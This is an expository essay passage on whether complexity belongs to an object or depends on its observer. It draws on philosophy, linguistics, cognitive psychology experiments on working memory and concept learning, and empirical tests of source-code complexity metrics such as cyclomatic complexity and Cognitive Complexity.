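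Simon's remark does not refute the intrinsic view. The repetition is in the square whether or not anyone notices it, and Kolmogorov complexity accounts for it by using the shortest description. But people can only use the descriptions they have found. *A simple model of scientific progress* (2016) faces this problem in measuring the complexity of scientific theories, and considers only formulations in languages that people can currently conceive. It defends this restriction as a limit of our knowledge, not a bias in the measure. If someone finds a simpler formulation of a theory, the theory's complexity goes down, and this counts as scientific progress.

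Bruce Edmonds, who surveyed dozens of complexity measures for his doctoral thesis, defines complexity relative to a language. In *What is Complexity?* (1995), he argues that complexity is unlikely to be a useful property of real objects, and that even making it relative to an observer "has problems". He applies the word only to expressions in a given language. An expression is complex to the extent that its overall behaviour is difficult to formulate, even with almost complete information about its parts and how they relate. In *Complexity and Scientific Modelling* (2000), Edmonds applies the same idea to science, attributing complexity to the model of a process rather than to the process itself.

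One reason for this position is that natural things have endless detail. Funes explains in a summary of the thesis that nobody can define the complexity of the earth as such, and that the question of its complexity only makes sense once an observer has modeled it.

Edmonds thought the *cyclomatic number* was one of the most satisfactory existing measures of complexity. It counts the independent loops in a diagram of an expression. Each operation and each symbol is a node, and a repeated symbol gets only one node. *Reconstructing Bologna*, which applies Edmonds's ideas to cities, gives the formula as the number of connecting lines minus the number of nodes, plus one.

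A shop can calculate the total for a price p with tax rate t as p + p × t. The diagram of this formula has four nodes (+, ×, p and t) and four lines, because p feeds into both operations, so its cyclomatic number is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. The shop can also calculate the total as p × (1 + t). This diagram has five nodes and four lines, so its cyclomatic number is 4 − 5 + 1 = 0. The two formulas always give the same total but differ in complexity. Edmonds considers this correct because the score belongs to the formula.

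This makes complexity easy to assign, but the observer still makes choices earlier, when building the model. Two engineers who model the same aircraft in different languages can get different scores. To decide which model to use, they still have to ask who will read it and for what purpose.

### Descriptions that mean the same

Russell Standish's *On Complexity and Emergence* gives the observer a more exact role. It starts with a line from *Romeo and Juliet*, "My ears have yet not drunk a hundred words". If an actor says "heard" instead of "drunk", an ordinary theatregoer will not notice, though someone who has played the scene many times might. For the theatregoer, the two texts are equivalent descriptions of the play, and so are many others.

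Let N be the number of symbols in the alphabet, and let ω(ℓ, x) be the number of descriptions up to length ℓ that the observer accepts as equivalent to x. Standish defines the complexity of x as

C(x) = ℓ log₂ N − log₂ ω(ℓ, x),

in the limit as ℓ grows. There are N^ℓ strings of length ℓ, so the formula amounts to −log₂ of the fraction of strings that would do in place of x. If the observer would accept half of all strings, the complexity is one bit. If the observer would accept one in thirty, it is Ashby's five bits.

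Suppose the theatregoer would accept either of two words of the same length at each of twenty places in the play. This multiplies the number of acceptable texts by 2²⁰, so the play is 20 bits less complex for the theatregoer than for an actor who notices every change.

Under the formula, the complexity of noise also depends on the observer. An observer who treats random strings as interchangeable puts nearly all strings of 1,000 coin tosses into a single class, so the complexity is close to zero. For an observer who needs one exact sequence, perhaps because it is an encryption key, the class contains only that string, and the complexity is 1,000 bits.

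But 1,000 zeros also score 1,000 bits if the observer accepts nothing else in their place, and few people would call them complex. Standish found a similar problem in a version of the measure for networks, where regular networks scored high and the network with every node linked to every other scored highest. The remedy is to count short descriptions such as "a thousand zeros" as equivalent too. This helps for networks, but nobody knows how to calculate the result efficiently.

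Standish's formula gives Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, if the descriptions are programs and two programs are equivalent when a chosen computer prints the same output for both. Kolmogorov complexity can therefore be seen as a relational measure in which the observer is a computer. An observer can also have a time limit. For a sailor who will spend only five minutes calculating by hand, Newton's laws and the tide table are not equivalent.

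### Relative and subjective

Standish thinks that scientists dislike observer-dependent definitions of complexity because they seem subjective, and that this may be why scientists have never agreed on one.

Many ordinary physical quantities are relative without being matters of opinion. A person with a mass of 60 kilograms weighs about 590 newtons on Earth and 97 on the Moon. The weight depends on where the person is, but anyone with a scale can measure it. Solubility depends on the liquid. About 36 grams of table salt dissolve in 100 grams of water at room temperature, and almost none dissolves in cooking oil. The question "Is salt soluble?" is incomplete until someone names the liquid, and then anyone can check the answer.

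Ashby's five bits are relative in the same way. They depend on the butcher's list of thirty meats, not on how complicated he feels brains are. Casti's count also follows from the family of descriptions and the rule for sorting them, regardless of how anyone feels about the machine.

Colour is a harder case because it involves experience. In 1989 the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term *response-dependent* for concepts that we explain through the responses of certain people in certain conditions. The usual pattern is:

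x is red if and only if x would look red to normal perceivers in daylight.

The relational view can use the same pattern for complexity. For example, a program might count as complex if and only if programmers with two years' training would need more than an hour to work out what it does. The conditions have to be specific. Another philosopher, Crispin Wright, pointed out that the pattern becomes trivial if it refers to "whatever conditions make people judge correctly", since it would then hold for mass and shape as well.

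A tomato stays red in a dark cupboard because it would look red if someone turned on the light. Similarly, a program that nobody is reading can still be complex. Casti suggests otherwise when he compares complexity to baseball pitches, which in an old joke are neither balls nor strikes until the umpire calls them. But an umpire's call stands even when the umpire saw the pitch badly. If complexity worked like this, every observer's verdict would be correct, and the charge of subjectivity would be fair. Casti also describes complexity as a latent property that an interaction brings out, which makes it more like solubility and avoids the problem.

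The comparison with colour also has a limit. Looking red to normal people may be all there is to being red. But when programmers take an hour to follow a program, we can usually ask for a further explanation, such as how many things they had to keep in mind at once. Their slowness is evidence of a mismatch between the program and what they can do. Complexity for a given task is therefore more like solubility, although the feeling of complexity is much like colour.

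### Ignorance and disagreement

Another objection is that a relational measure confuses complexity with ignorance. The novice finds the watch complex only because they haven't learned how it works, so perhaps the measure describes only the novice's lack of knowledge.

One of Casti's examples gives this objection some support. Suppose an observer records only the first two digits of each number. To this observer, 123 and 124 look identical, and so do 234 and 235. But 123 × 234 is 28,782 and 124 × 235 is 29,140, so inputs that look the same give results that look different. Casti treats such surprises as a sign of complexity and says they always come from an incomplete description. In this example, the surprise disappears if the observer also records the third digit.

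Not all cases are like this. The neurophysiologist knows more about brains than the butcher does, yet by Ashby's measure brains are more complex to the neurophysiologist, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Edmonds explicitly separates complexity from ignorance. His definition assumes that the observer already has nearly all the facts about the parts, so the remaining difficulty is getting from the parts to the whole. For example, a beginner who has learned the rules of chess knows exactly what every piece can do but still can't tell who is winning.

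Physics also has a quantity that seems to measure ignorance but has a definite value. The entropy of a gas is

S = k ln W,

where k is a constant and W is the number of arrangements of the molecules that fit the gas's temperature, pressure and other large-scale properties. The physicist E. T. Jaynes described entropy as a measure of how ignorant we are of the actual arrangement. Kenneth and Jonathan Denbigh, whom Standish cites in reply, insisted that it is fully objective, because it depends only on which large-scale properties we use. Two observers who choose the same properties and the same description of the molecules will agree on the entropy, even if one of them has never studied gases before.

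Part of the objection still holds. Once someone has learned the blocks in Simon's square of letters, their description of it shrinks from 64 symbols to 35, although the square is the same. Readers given only the lower figure can't tell whether the object changed or the observer learned something. Anyone reporting a relational measure therefore has to state what the observer knew at the time.

Critics can also say that the relational view makes disagreement impossible. If one engineer calls a program complex and another calls it simple, each may be right relative to themselves, and they have nothing to argue about. Some apparent disagreements are like this. Two people arguing about whether salt dissolves do not really disagree if one is thinking of water and the other of oil.

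But once they have settled on water, one of them can be wrong, and the same is true of complexity. Two people can agree on a task and an observer and still disagree about the number of bits, or about how long a trained programmer would need. They can settle the dispute by calculating or running a test. People can even be wrong about themselves, like the engineer who calls a program simple and then predicts its output incorrectly. Edmonds (2012) makes a similar point in *Complexity and Context-Dependency*. He expects models of complex systems to hold only in particular contexts, but argues that this is not relativism.

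Standish goes too far in the other direction by claiming, in *The importance of the observer in science*, that complexity is meaningless if observers cannot agree on how to categorise a system. The butcher and the neurophysiologist categorise brains differently, but both of their complexity figures have a clear meaning, even though they can't be used to answer the same question.

### Which observer?

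The relational view is hardest to apply when the observer is unspecified. Engineers call an aircraft system complex without adding "for a pilot" or "for a newly hired inspector". If any observer counts, every object has an unlimited number of complexities, and a claim about "its complexity" contains very little information.

Standish replies that there is a natural choice of observer wherever the concept of complexity applies. Biologists, for instance, have a reasonably clear notion of a species. In principle, they could use it with detailed knowledge of the genetic code to decide which genomes count as equivalent, and so estimate the complexity of different species. In many engineering jobs, the fairly obvious choice is the person who has to do the work. A manual for replacing an aircraft's brakes is for mechanics, and its writers can find out what mechanics know.

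Other cases have several natural observers. A program's author, the person who takes it over and the auditor who checks it for fraud all have good reasons to ask how complex it is. A company can't calculate which of them matters most. The relational view at least makes it clear that the company has to decide whose work to make easier, which a single complexity score would hide.

A measure of complexity must specify what the observer can do as well as who the observer is. Simplicity Theory, an account of how people judge complexity, represents an observer as a machine with that person's knowledge and computing ability. Anyone who knows numbers can compress the series 122333444455555 to "n repeated n times", while someone who doesn't recognise the digits has to copy fifteen unfamiliar shapes. *A Concept of Complexity for the Social Sciences* (1998) goes further and argues that nobody can define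 complexity without first modelling how the individual thinks. It uses complexity to measure how far people trust the categories by which they sort their experience.

An intrinsic measure of complexity needs only the object and some conventions, but a relational one may also need a theory of the person, which is a real drawback. Ashby avoided this by counting only what the butcher has to distinguish, so we can't tell from his measure whether a given butcher will find the job hard.

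### The same argument among linguists

Linguists have tried both kinds of measure on human languages. In the twentieth century, many held that all languages are about equally complex. Arkadiev (2024) quotes Charles Hockett saying so in 1958, though Hockett presented it as an impression because objective measurement was difficult. Arkadiev also quotes Wouter Kusters's objection that nobody could refute the claim. Whenever one part of a language turns out to be more complex, a defender can say that another part must be simpler.

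Linguists needed a measure of complexity to test the claim, but they disagreed about what kind. Miestamo (2008) distinguishes an absolute approach, which counts the parts of a language system, from a relative one, which considers effort and difficulty for the people who use it. Östen Dahl took the absolute approach, and in a passage that *Linguistic complexity* quotes, he calls complexity "an objective property of a system" and separates it from difficulty. Kusters argues for a relative notion in *Complexity in linguistic theory, language learning and language change*, and his earlier work took adult learners as the observers.

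Joseph's *Why Does Language Complexity Resist Measurement?* shows that the absolute approach depends heavily on what the linguist decides to count, even though a grammar book lists the parts. "From the men" is *adamlardan* in Turkish, which divides into *adam* (man), *lar* (plural) and *dan* (from). In Latin it is *hominibus*, whose ending *-ibus* expresses both the plural and the case and can't be divided. Turkish is more complex if the linguist counts the pieces, but Latin is more complex if the measure is how clearly each form matches one meaning.

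Even a system's list of parts can be in doubt. In one comparison that Joseph examines, Standard English has seven personal pronouns. The count leaves out *one*, as well as *y'all* and other plural forms of *you* that English speakers understand even if they don't use them. Joseph argues that such choices involve hidden judgments about what belongs to a language, and that these judgments make complexity so hard to measure.

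The relative approach gives different answers for different people. Joseph notes that no one has shown any language to be harder than another for children to learn as their first. With young children as observers, all languages may be equally complex, as the old doctrine held. Adult learners do notice differences. Joseph, an English speaker, found Cantonese simple because its words have no inflections, but had trouble with its tones. Speakers and listeners can also have opposite interests. The Spanish phrase *las casas blancas* ("the white houses") marks the plural on all three words. The repetition is extra work for someone learning to speak, but it helps a listener who misses an ending.

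In *On Measuring Language Complexity as Relative to the Conveyed Linguistic Information*, the mathematician Relja Vulanović (2007) proposed judging a grammar against the information it conveys. Kikongo, a language of central Africa, has four kinds of past tense, and Japanese has one. By an absolute count, this part of Kikongo is more complex. Vulanović argues that each tense conveys something different, so the extra forms may give Kikongo speakers more information. This measure is relative to the grammar's function and needs no theory of how speakers think.

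*Choice and complexity* concluded that absolute complexity does not necessarily cause relative complexity, although many linguists had assumed that the two rise together. The study tested this assumption on cases where a grammar offers more than one way to say the same thing. Such choices make the grammar longer to describe. If they also made it harder to use, speakers should hesitate and stumble more where they have to choose, so the study looked for this effect in recorded conversations.

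*Complexity and Difficulty in Second Language Acquisition* (Bulté, Housen and Pallotti, 2025) proposes reserving "complexity" for formal, structural properties and using "difficulty" for the burden on learners. *Complexity Is a “Markedly Complex Idea”*, a commentary on the article, calls this one of its most challenging proposals. The distinction would end some of the confusion, since people would no longer use one word for different things. But linguists would still have to decide whether to count the pieces of *adamlardan* or the meanings combined in *-ibus*, and they would still have to study learners to know what learners find difficult.

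## What makes a system hard for a human mind to follow?

Ashby's measure does not specify how hard a butcher finds it to recognise a sheep's brain. That depends on what people can do in their heads. Psychologists usually test this with simple material such as digits, chess positions and logical rules, which lets them change one source of difficulty while holding the others constant.

### How much people can keep in mind

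*Working memory* keeps information available for a few seconds while a person uses it. Someone adding 79 and 86 in their head may add 9 and 6 first, and then must remember the 5 and the carried 1 while adding the tens.

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) suggests that the amount people can repeat from memory is limited by the number of *chunks* rather than the number of bits. A chunk is a group of items that a person's memory handles as one unit because of earlier learning. A word is one chunk to someone who knows the language, even though it contains several sounds. People can repeat about seven random decimal digits, which carry about 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in all. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so a limit of 23 bits would allow only two or three words, but people could repeat about five. They could repeat about nine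 binary digits, which carry only nine bits in all.

People can remember more by making their chunks larger. Miller describes how Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. Smith could remember 12 of the new digits, which stood for 36 binary digits when each replaced a group of three. With larger groups, Smith reached about 40 binary digits.

Seven is probably too high an estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory, because people taking a memory test can raise their scores by grouping the items or silently repeating them. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) reviews experiments that made this difficult, for example by having people say one word over and over during the test. Adults then remembered three to five chunks, or about four on average. Cowan gives the example of the letters *fbicbsibmirs*.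 Twelve separate letters are too many to remember, but someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks.

Psychologists still dispute how many items working memory can hold. Some think it has no fixed number of slots, and that memories instead fade with time or interfere with one another. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares a four-unit model with a seven-unit one.

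Researchers also disagree about what people lose when a list gets too long. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and tested them on one word from each. They made more mistakes with longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list, and hardly ever chose a word they had not seen. They remembered the words but forgot which one went where. A mechanic with this problem would remember all six valves of a machine but mix up which pipe each one controls.

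### Chunks in chess

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) let three players, from novice to master, study a chess position for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The stronger players remembered more. They put pieces down in quick bursts, and the pieces in a burst were usually related in the game, as when one defended another. Chase and Simon treated each burst as a chunk. Masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are arranged at random, so better memory alone can't explain it.

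Chase and Simon thought that a master might remember about seven chunks of up to four or five pieces. But a hand can hold only about that many chess pieces, so Gobet and Clarkson, in *Chunks in expert memory*, tested twelve players with both a physical board and a computer display, using positions of about 25 pieces. In most cases the players recalled no more than three chunks, but on the computer the masters' chunks contained up to 15 pieces.

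A master can see a chess position as two or three units where a novice sees more than twenty, as the relational view would predict. But the master's knowledge helps only if the position contains patterns that occur in real games, and whether it does is a property of the position.

### Variables that people have to relate at once

The number of chunks explains only part of the difficulty. The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" states three simple facts: the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. Readers struggle with it because they can't be sure who did what until they have worked out the whole sentence.

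*Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) defines the complexity of a mental process as the number of interacting variables that a person must consider at once in its most complex step. In the paper's example, if your choice of restaurant depends only on how much money you have, you are relating two variables. If a special occasion makes you spend more, but mainly when you have plenty of money, you are relating three. Hunger might add a fourth. Counting the peas in a box takes many more steps, but it is easy because no step involves many variables.

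One of the two ways people make such problems manageable is to split them into steps, a method called *segmentation*. In another of Halford and colleagues' examples, taken from the educational psychologist John Sweller, Friday falls five days after the day before yesterday, and the problem is to work out what day tomorrow is. Counting back five days from Friday gives Sunday as the day before yesterday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. It is hard to find these steps, though each is easy to carry out.

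People can also combine several variables into a single chunk. Speed depends on distance and time, but a driver only has to read one number on a dial. *Planning Following Stroke* points out that the driver then temporarily loses access to the relations inside the chunk. The dial is enough for obeying a speed limit, but not for working out how the speed would change if the same trip took twice as long.

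Halford and three colleagues looked for the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They tested 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading graphs of experimental results. In each problem, participants completed a description so that it matched a bar graph. In a problem about cakes, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable could change the size of that difference, and so on. Every variable had two values.

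The researchers compared two small problems with one large problem that had the same total number of bars and about as many words. For example, one graph with three variables has eight bars, as many as two graphs with two variables each. The large problem required participants to consider more variables at once without giving them more material.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on problems with four interacting variables than on problems with three. With five, they did no better than chance. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), some people working on the four-variable problems made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". In the same piece, Halford warned that workers who face too many variables may switch to a simplified version of the task that doesn't take everything into account,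 and so make the wrong decision.

The limit of four depends partly on how one counts. Under the 1998 paper's rule, a graph of four interacting variables also includes a fifth, the outcome shown by the bars. But the wording of the problems encouraged people to treat one difference, such as the preference for fresh cakes, as a single thing. The experiment gives good evidence of a steep drop, but an exact limit of four is less certain.

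### Measuring mental load

Sweller's *cognitive load theory*, from the 1980s, applies a similar idea to teaching. It uses the term *element interactivity* for the number of pieces of information a learner has to consider together because they affect one another. A student can learn the chemical symbols for iron and copper separately, but has to keep track of several substances at once to balance an equation, because changing one number can mean having to change others. Element interactivity also depends on the learner, because an experienced chemist can treat a familiar reaction as one element.

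Critics object that researchers can't easily measure cognitive load independently of its supposed effects. In many studies, learners rate their own mental effort after a task, and a low rating may mean that the task was easy or that the learner gave up. The educational researcher Ton de Jong argued in 2010 that cognitive load theory could explain almost any result after the fact. A researcher can say that a demanding lesson imposed the harmful kind of load if students learn less from it, or the useful kind if they learn more.

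Halford and colleagues list other signs of load, such as bodily arousal, brain activity, and how much worse people do on a second task performed at the same time. These also reflect the effort a person makes, which may differ from the effort the task requires. Relational complexity avoids some of this circularity because an analyst can count the variables before anyone attempts the task. But the count has to match how people actually do the task, which researchers often have to find out by experiment.

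### Concepts with short and long rules

If people compress what they learn, things with short descriptions should be easier to learn. Psychologists have tested this with *Boolean concepts*, which sort objects by yes-or-no features. Suppose each card in a set shows a shape that is white or black, square or round, and small or large, so there are eight possible cards. A concept includes three of them:

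- small white square
- large white square
- small white circle.

This list uses nine feature words, but the rule "white, and either square or small" picks out the same cards with three. *Minimum complexity drives regulatory logic in Boolean models of living systems* works through the same reduction in symbols. The *Boolean complexity* of a concept is the number of feature words in its shortest formula, so here it is 3.

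The small white square, the large white circle and the large black square also form a set of three cards, but any two of them differ in two features, so no part of the list can be merged in the same way. The shortest rule for this set that uses only "and", "or" and "not" is at least twice as long.

In a 2000 study in *Nature*, the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested 41 types of Boolean concept. Participants saw which objects belonged to a concept and which did not, then classified them from memory. Feldman concluded that a concept's difficulty is directly proportional to its Boolean complexity. This measure resembles Kolmogorov complexity but uses a small logical language instead of a universal computer.

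Ronaldo Vigo later found that some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible, a problem that *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* also notes. For example, one can write "at least two of white, square and small" as "white and square, or white and small, or square and small", which uses six feature words, or as "white and either square or small, or else square and small", which uses five. With the shorter formulas, Boolean complexity no longer predicted the order of difficulty for six types of concept that psychologists had studied since 1961.

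The score also depends on which operations the language has. *Context, Content, and the Occasional Costs of Implicature Computation* distinguishes the inclusive "or", which allows both options, from the exclusive "or", which doesn't. With only "and", "or" and "not", the rule "white or square but not both" becomes "white and not square, or square and not white", which uses four feature words. If the exclusive "or" is a basic operation, the rule needs only two.

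In *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016), Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman compared sets of basic logical operations, using large experiments in which people learned rules from examples. A rich set matched people's answers better than a minimal one. So the length of a rule's shortest formula in a minimal logical language may not be the best predictor of how hard the rule is to learn.

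Several rules may also fit the same examples. In *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*, Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021) designed concepts that fit an "and" rule if the learner looks at some features and an "or" rule if the learner looks at others. A researcher can't tell from the length of the shortest rule which features a learner has noticed.

### A mental language for sequences

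Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues tested the same idea in *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (2021), using sequences made of two sounds or two images. They assumed people store a sequence as a short program in a mental language. This language has commands for repeating an item, switching to the other item, and repeating groups, including groups inside other groups. For example, AABBAABBAABBAABB has a short program, "two of one, two of the other, four times", while most sequences of sixteen items need a much longer one.

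In five experiments, participants became familiar with a sequence and then tried to detect wrong items in it. They detected errors more reliably in sequences that a shorter program could produce, and rated those sequences as simpler. Program length predicted the results better than six earlier theories of how people encode sequences.

In *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory*, Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity while people listened to sixteen-sound sequences. Among familiar sequences, those with longer programs produced more activity but a weaker response to a wrong sound, as one would expect if people could predict them less well. The active regions overlapped much more with areas used for calculation than with areas used for language.

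These results support one particular mental language, and a different one could make other predictions. Consider the sequence

AABABBBAABBBABAA.

Suppose the second half of a sixteen-item sequence is the first half backwards. A language with a "reverse" command can describe the sequence by listing the first eight items and reversing them. In a language with only "repeat" and "switch" commands, the program has to list nearly all sixteen. The two languages lead to different predictions about how hard the sequence is for people, and only an experiment with people can show which prediction is right. Researchers have to choose the commands before they see the results, because otherwise they could explain almost any failed prediction by adding another command.

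Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of computer in the same way, especially for strings this short. But psychologists can settle which language to use in a way that mathematicians can't, because they are looking for the one people use and don't need one that is natural in general.

### Problems that are hard for people and computers

Some measures predict human difficulty without assuming a mental language at all. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, took theirs from computer science and tested it on three kinds of puzzle, each with a yes-or-no answer:

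- In the travelling salesperson problem, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a path of limited length could connect 20 cities on a map.
- In a logic puzzle, they had up to 110 seconds to decide whether some setting of five variables would turn on every light bulb on the screen.
- In the knapsack problem, they had 25 seconds to decide whether some of six items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

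The main idea is that a question is hard when its answer is nearly the opposite. For the knapsack, the measure is

|target value − best possible value| / total value of all items.

Suppose the items are worth 100 in total and the best set that fits is worth 62. If the target is 60, the score is 0.02 and the question is hard, because few sets reach the target. If the target is 35, the score is 0.27 and the question is easy, because many sets reach it. A target of 90 gives 0.28 and is also easy, because no set comes close.

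People were less accurate in all three puzzles when the score was close to zero. The score explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling salesperson problems, 47% between knapsack problems and 17% between logic puzzles. The last figure is hard to interpret because every logic puzzle with the answer "yes" has a score of zero. People took longer on logic puzzles with more light bulbs, but they did not make significantly more mistakes.

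*How Humans Solve Complex Problems* reports a related result for a version of the knapsack problem in which people look for the best set of items. An obvious strategy is to keep adding the item with the most value for its weight. *Not so smart?* scores a problem's difficulty by counting how many items someone has to choose correctly before this strategy finds the best set. In two studies of the same problems, one of them with 124 people, participants were less successful on problems with higher scores. Unlike Franco and colleagues' measure, this score is based on a particular strategy.

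Franco and colleagues conclude that difficulty comes partly from the problem itself, regardless of the method or machine used to solve it. This is the best evidence for the intrinsic view among these experiments, because their formula doesn't include human memory or knowledge. But the score depends on the task as well as the items, since the same six items make an easy question with a target of 35 and a hard one with a target of 60. The researchers also used trials with people to choose the size of the travelling salesperson and logic puzzles, so that participants would get about 85% of the answers right. Their measure predicts which of two puzzles of this size is harder, but not what size a person can manage.

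### What the observer and the object contribute

People differ in what they treat as one unit and how many units they can relate at once. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. The same problem with four interacting variables can therefore be too hard for a child but manageable for that person fifteen years later.

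The system determines which patterns there are to learn and which variables depend on one another. Training can teach a chess master thousands of patterns, but if the pieces are shuffled, few of those patterns will be on the board. And if the effect of each of four variables depends on the other three, someone who needs the exact answer can't treat them separately.

How many of these variables someone has to consider together also depends on the task. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* argues that a system's total number of variables is a misleading measure of its complexity, since the people controlling it usually decide on one input at a time. Information that matters for finding out how the system works may also be irrelevant to running it. A heating plant with forty independent valves can be easier to run than one with five valves whose effects depend on one another. An operator may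 eventually learn to treat those five as one familiar setting, but will then have trouble predicting what happens when a single valve sticks.

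## Do measures computed from source code predict how hard it is to understand?

Many software companies already measure complexity from source code alone, using a tool that scores each new piece of code and warns the programmer if the score is too high. Peitek, Apel and colleagues report in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* that the popular tool SonarQube flags any method (a named block of code that does one job) whose cyclomatic complexity is above 10. Programmers call such scores *metrics* and use them partly to find code that their colleagues will struggle to understand. Researchers can test how well this works by giving people code to read and comparing their performance with the scores.

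### Four metrics

The simplest metric is the number of *lines of code*, which usually leaves out blank lines and comments.

In 1977 Maurice Halstead proposed counting symbols instead. Some symbols are operators, such as + and =, and the others are operands, such as names and numbers. If a program has N symbols in total and η different ones, its *Halstead volume* is

V = N log₂ η.

A program's volume is the number of bits needed to write it down when all its symbols have codes of the same length. The shop's formula p + p × t has five symbols, four of them different, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. The formula p × (1 + t) also has five symbols if we ignore the brackets, but they are all different, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 5 ≈ 11.6. The second formula is therefore slightly more complex by Halstead's measure, though it was simpler by Edmonds's count of loops. Halstead's other measures use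 the same counts. His "difficulty", for instance, is high when a program has many different operators and uses the same operands repeatedly.

Thomas McCabe's *cyclomatic complexity*, from 1976, applies a count like Edmonds's to the order in which a program's steps can run. Draw a flow chart with a box for each step and an arrow to each step that can come next. The score is

M = arrows − boxes + 2,

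which is the number of independent paths through the code. The formula adds two where Edmonds's adds one, because no arrow leads from the end of the chart back to the start. There is also a shortcut for ordinary code: count the points where the program chooses between two ways to continue, and add one.

SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, introduced *Cognitive Complexity* in 2017 to measure how understandable code is. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) summarize its rules in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*. Each break in the code's linear flow, such as a loop or a condition, adds one point, plus another for each level of nesting around it. A loop inside a loop therefore adds two points, and a third loop inside those adds three. A `switch`, which picks one of several listed cases, adds one point however many cases it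 lists.

### One function in two forms

This function, in the programming language Java, returns the number of days in a month, ignoring leap years:

```java
int days(int month) {
  switch (month) {
    case 2:  return 28;
    case 4:
    case 6:
    case 9:
    case 11: return 30;
    default: return 31;
  }
}
```

The next function returns the same answer for every month from 1 to 12:

```java
int days(int month) {
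  if (month != 2) {
    if ((month + month / 8) % 2 == 0) {
      return 30;
    }
    return 31;
  }
  return 28;
}
```

The first form has five `case` labels, each counted as a decision, so its cyclomatic complexity is 5 + 1 = 6. The second has two `if` statements, so its cyclomatic complexity is 2 + 1 = 3. Under Cognitive Complexity, the first form scores 1 for the whole `switch`. The second scores 3, with one point for the outer `if` and two for the inner one because it is nested.

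| | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of cases | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Nested conditions | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The list is twice as complex as the nested version by cyclomatic complexity, but only a third as complex by Cognitive Complexity. Neither score accounts for the formula in the nested version, which is probably the hardest part to follow. Java drops the remainder when it calculates `month / 8`, so the result is 0 up to July and 1 from August. Adding this to the month number gives an odd total for both July and August, which each have 31 days. A reader who doesn't see this has to work through the months one by one.

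Hao, Durães and colleagues (2025), in *NRevisit*, point out that cyclomatic complexity really measures how hard code is to test. A tester needs six tests to run every branch of the first form and three for the second, and these numbers equal the cyclomatic scores. They are the same for every tester, so the intrinsic view works well for this narrow task. But the three tests could all pass even if the programmer had forgotten to add `month / 8`, because that mistake only affects the months from August on.

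### A test of 121 metrics

In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested 121 metrics, which did not include Cognitive Complexity. Most measured the code, including its length, its cyclomatic complexity and the words in its names. Eleven measured the documentation, and five measured the programmer's experience or how widely used the code's external dependencies were.

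The researchers took 50 methods of roughly 30 to 70 lines from ten real Java systems. They gave up to eight methods each to 63 people, 13 of them professional developers and the rest students. Participants could look things up on the web. When someone said they understood a method, it disappeared from the screen and three questions followed, such as what an abbreviation in the code meant or why the method called another one. The study produced 444 evaluations.

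After metrics that largely duplicated one another were removed, 73 remained. None had a correlation stronger than about 0.16 with any measure of understanding, and 51 had practically no correlation with any of them. These correlations compare orderings and run from −1 to 1. A value of 0.16 means that the metric puts two randomly chosen evaluations in the right order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. One of the two strongest correlations was in an unexpected direction, since people understood methods slightly less well when the blocks inside them shared more vocabulary. The correlation for years of Java experience was only 0.13. Combining metrics helped, but the best model still misjudged a third of the evaluations when predicting whether someone had understood a method.

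Understanding varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. The two amounts were close, and both include some chance variation, so the experiment doesn't show that the code hardly matters. However, none of these metrics captured much of what made some methods harder than others. The questions also put the metrics at a disadvantage, because a count of branches can't indicate whether a reader knows what "CMS" stands for.

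Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of code that is easy to read but not necessarily easy to understand. Four short lines with clear names fetch a website's cookies and attach them to a request. But someone who has never used the library can't tell from those lines whether the call that fetches the cookies might return nothing or cause an error. A defender of the intrinsic view could treat the library as part of the object and have the metric cover it too, but the score would then be far too high for a programmer who already knows the library.

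Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In about a fifth of the evaluations, they said they understood the method but then got at least two of the three questions wrong.

### Cognitive Complexity on pooled data

Muñoz Barón and colleagues got a more favourable result. They took data from ten earlier experiments, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations, calculated the Cognitive Complexity of each piece, and compared it with how people had done on that piece.

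| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of how understandable the code was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

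People took longer to read code with a higher score and rated it as harder to understand, but they made hardly any more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensated for difficult code by spending more time on it. If so, the metric can help a team estimate how long a review will take, but it is little help in predicting whether the reviewers will make mistakes.

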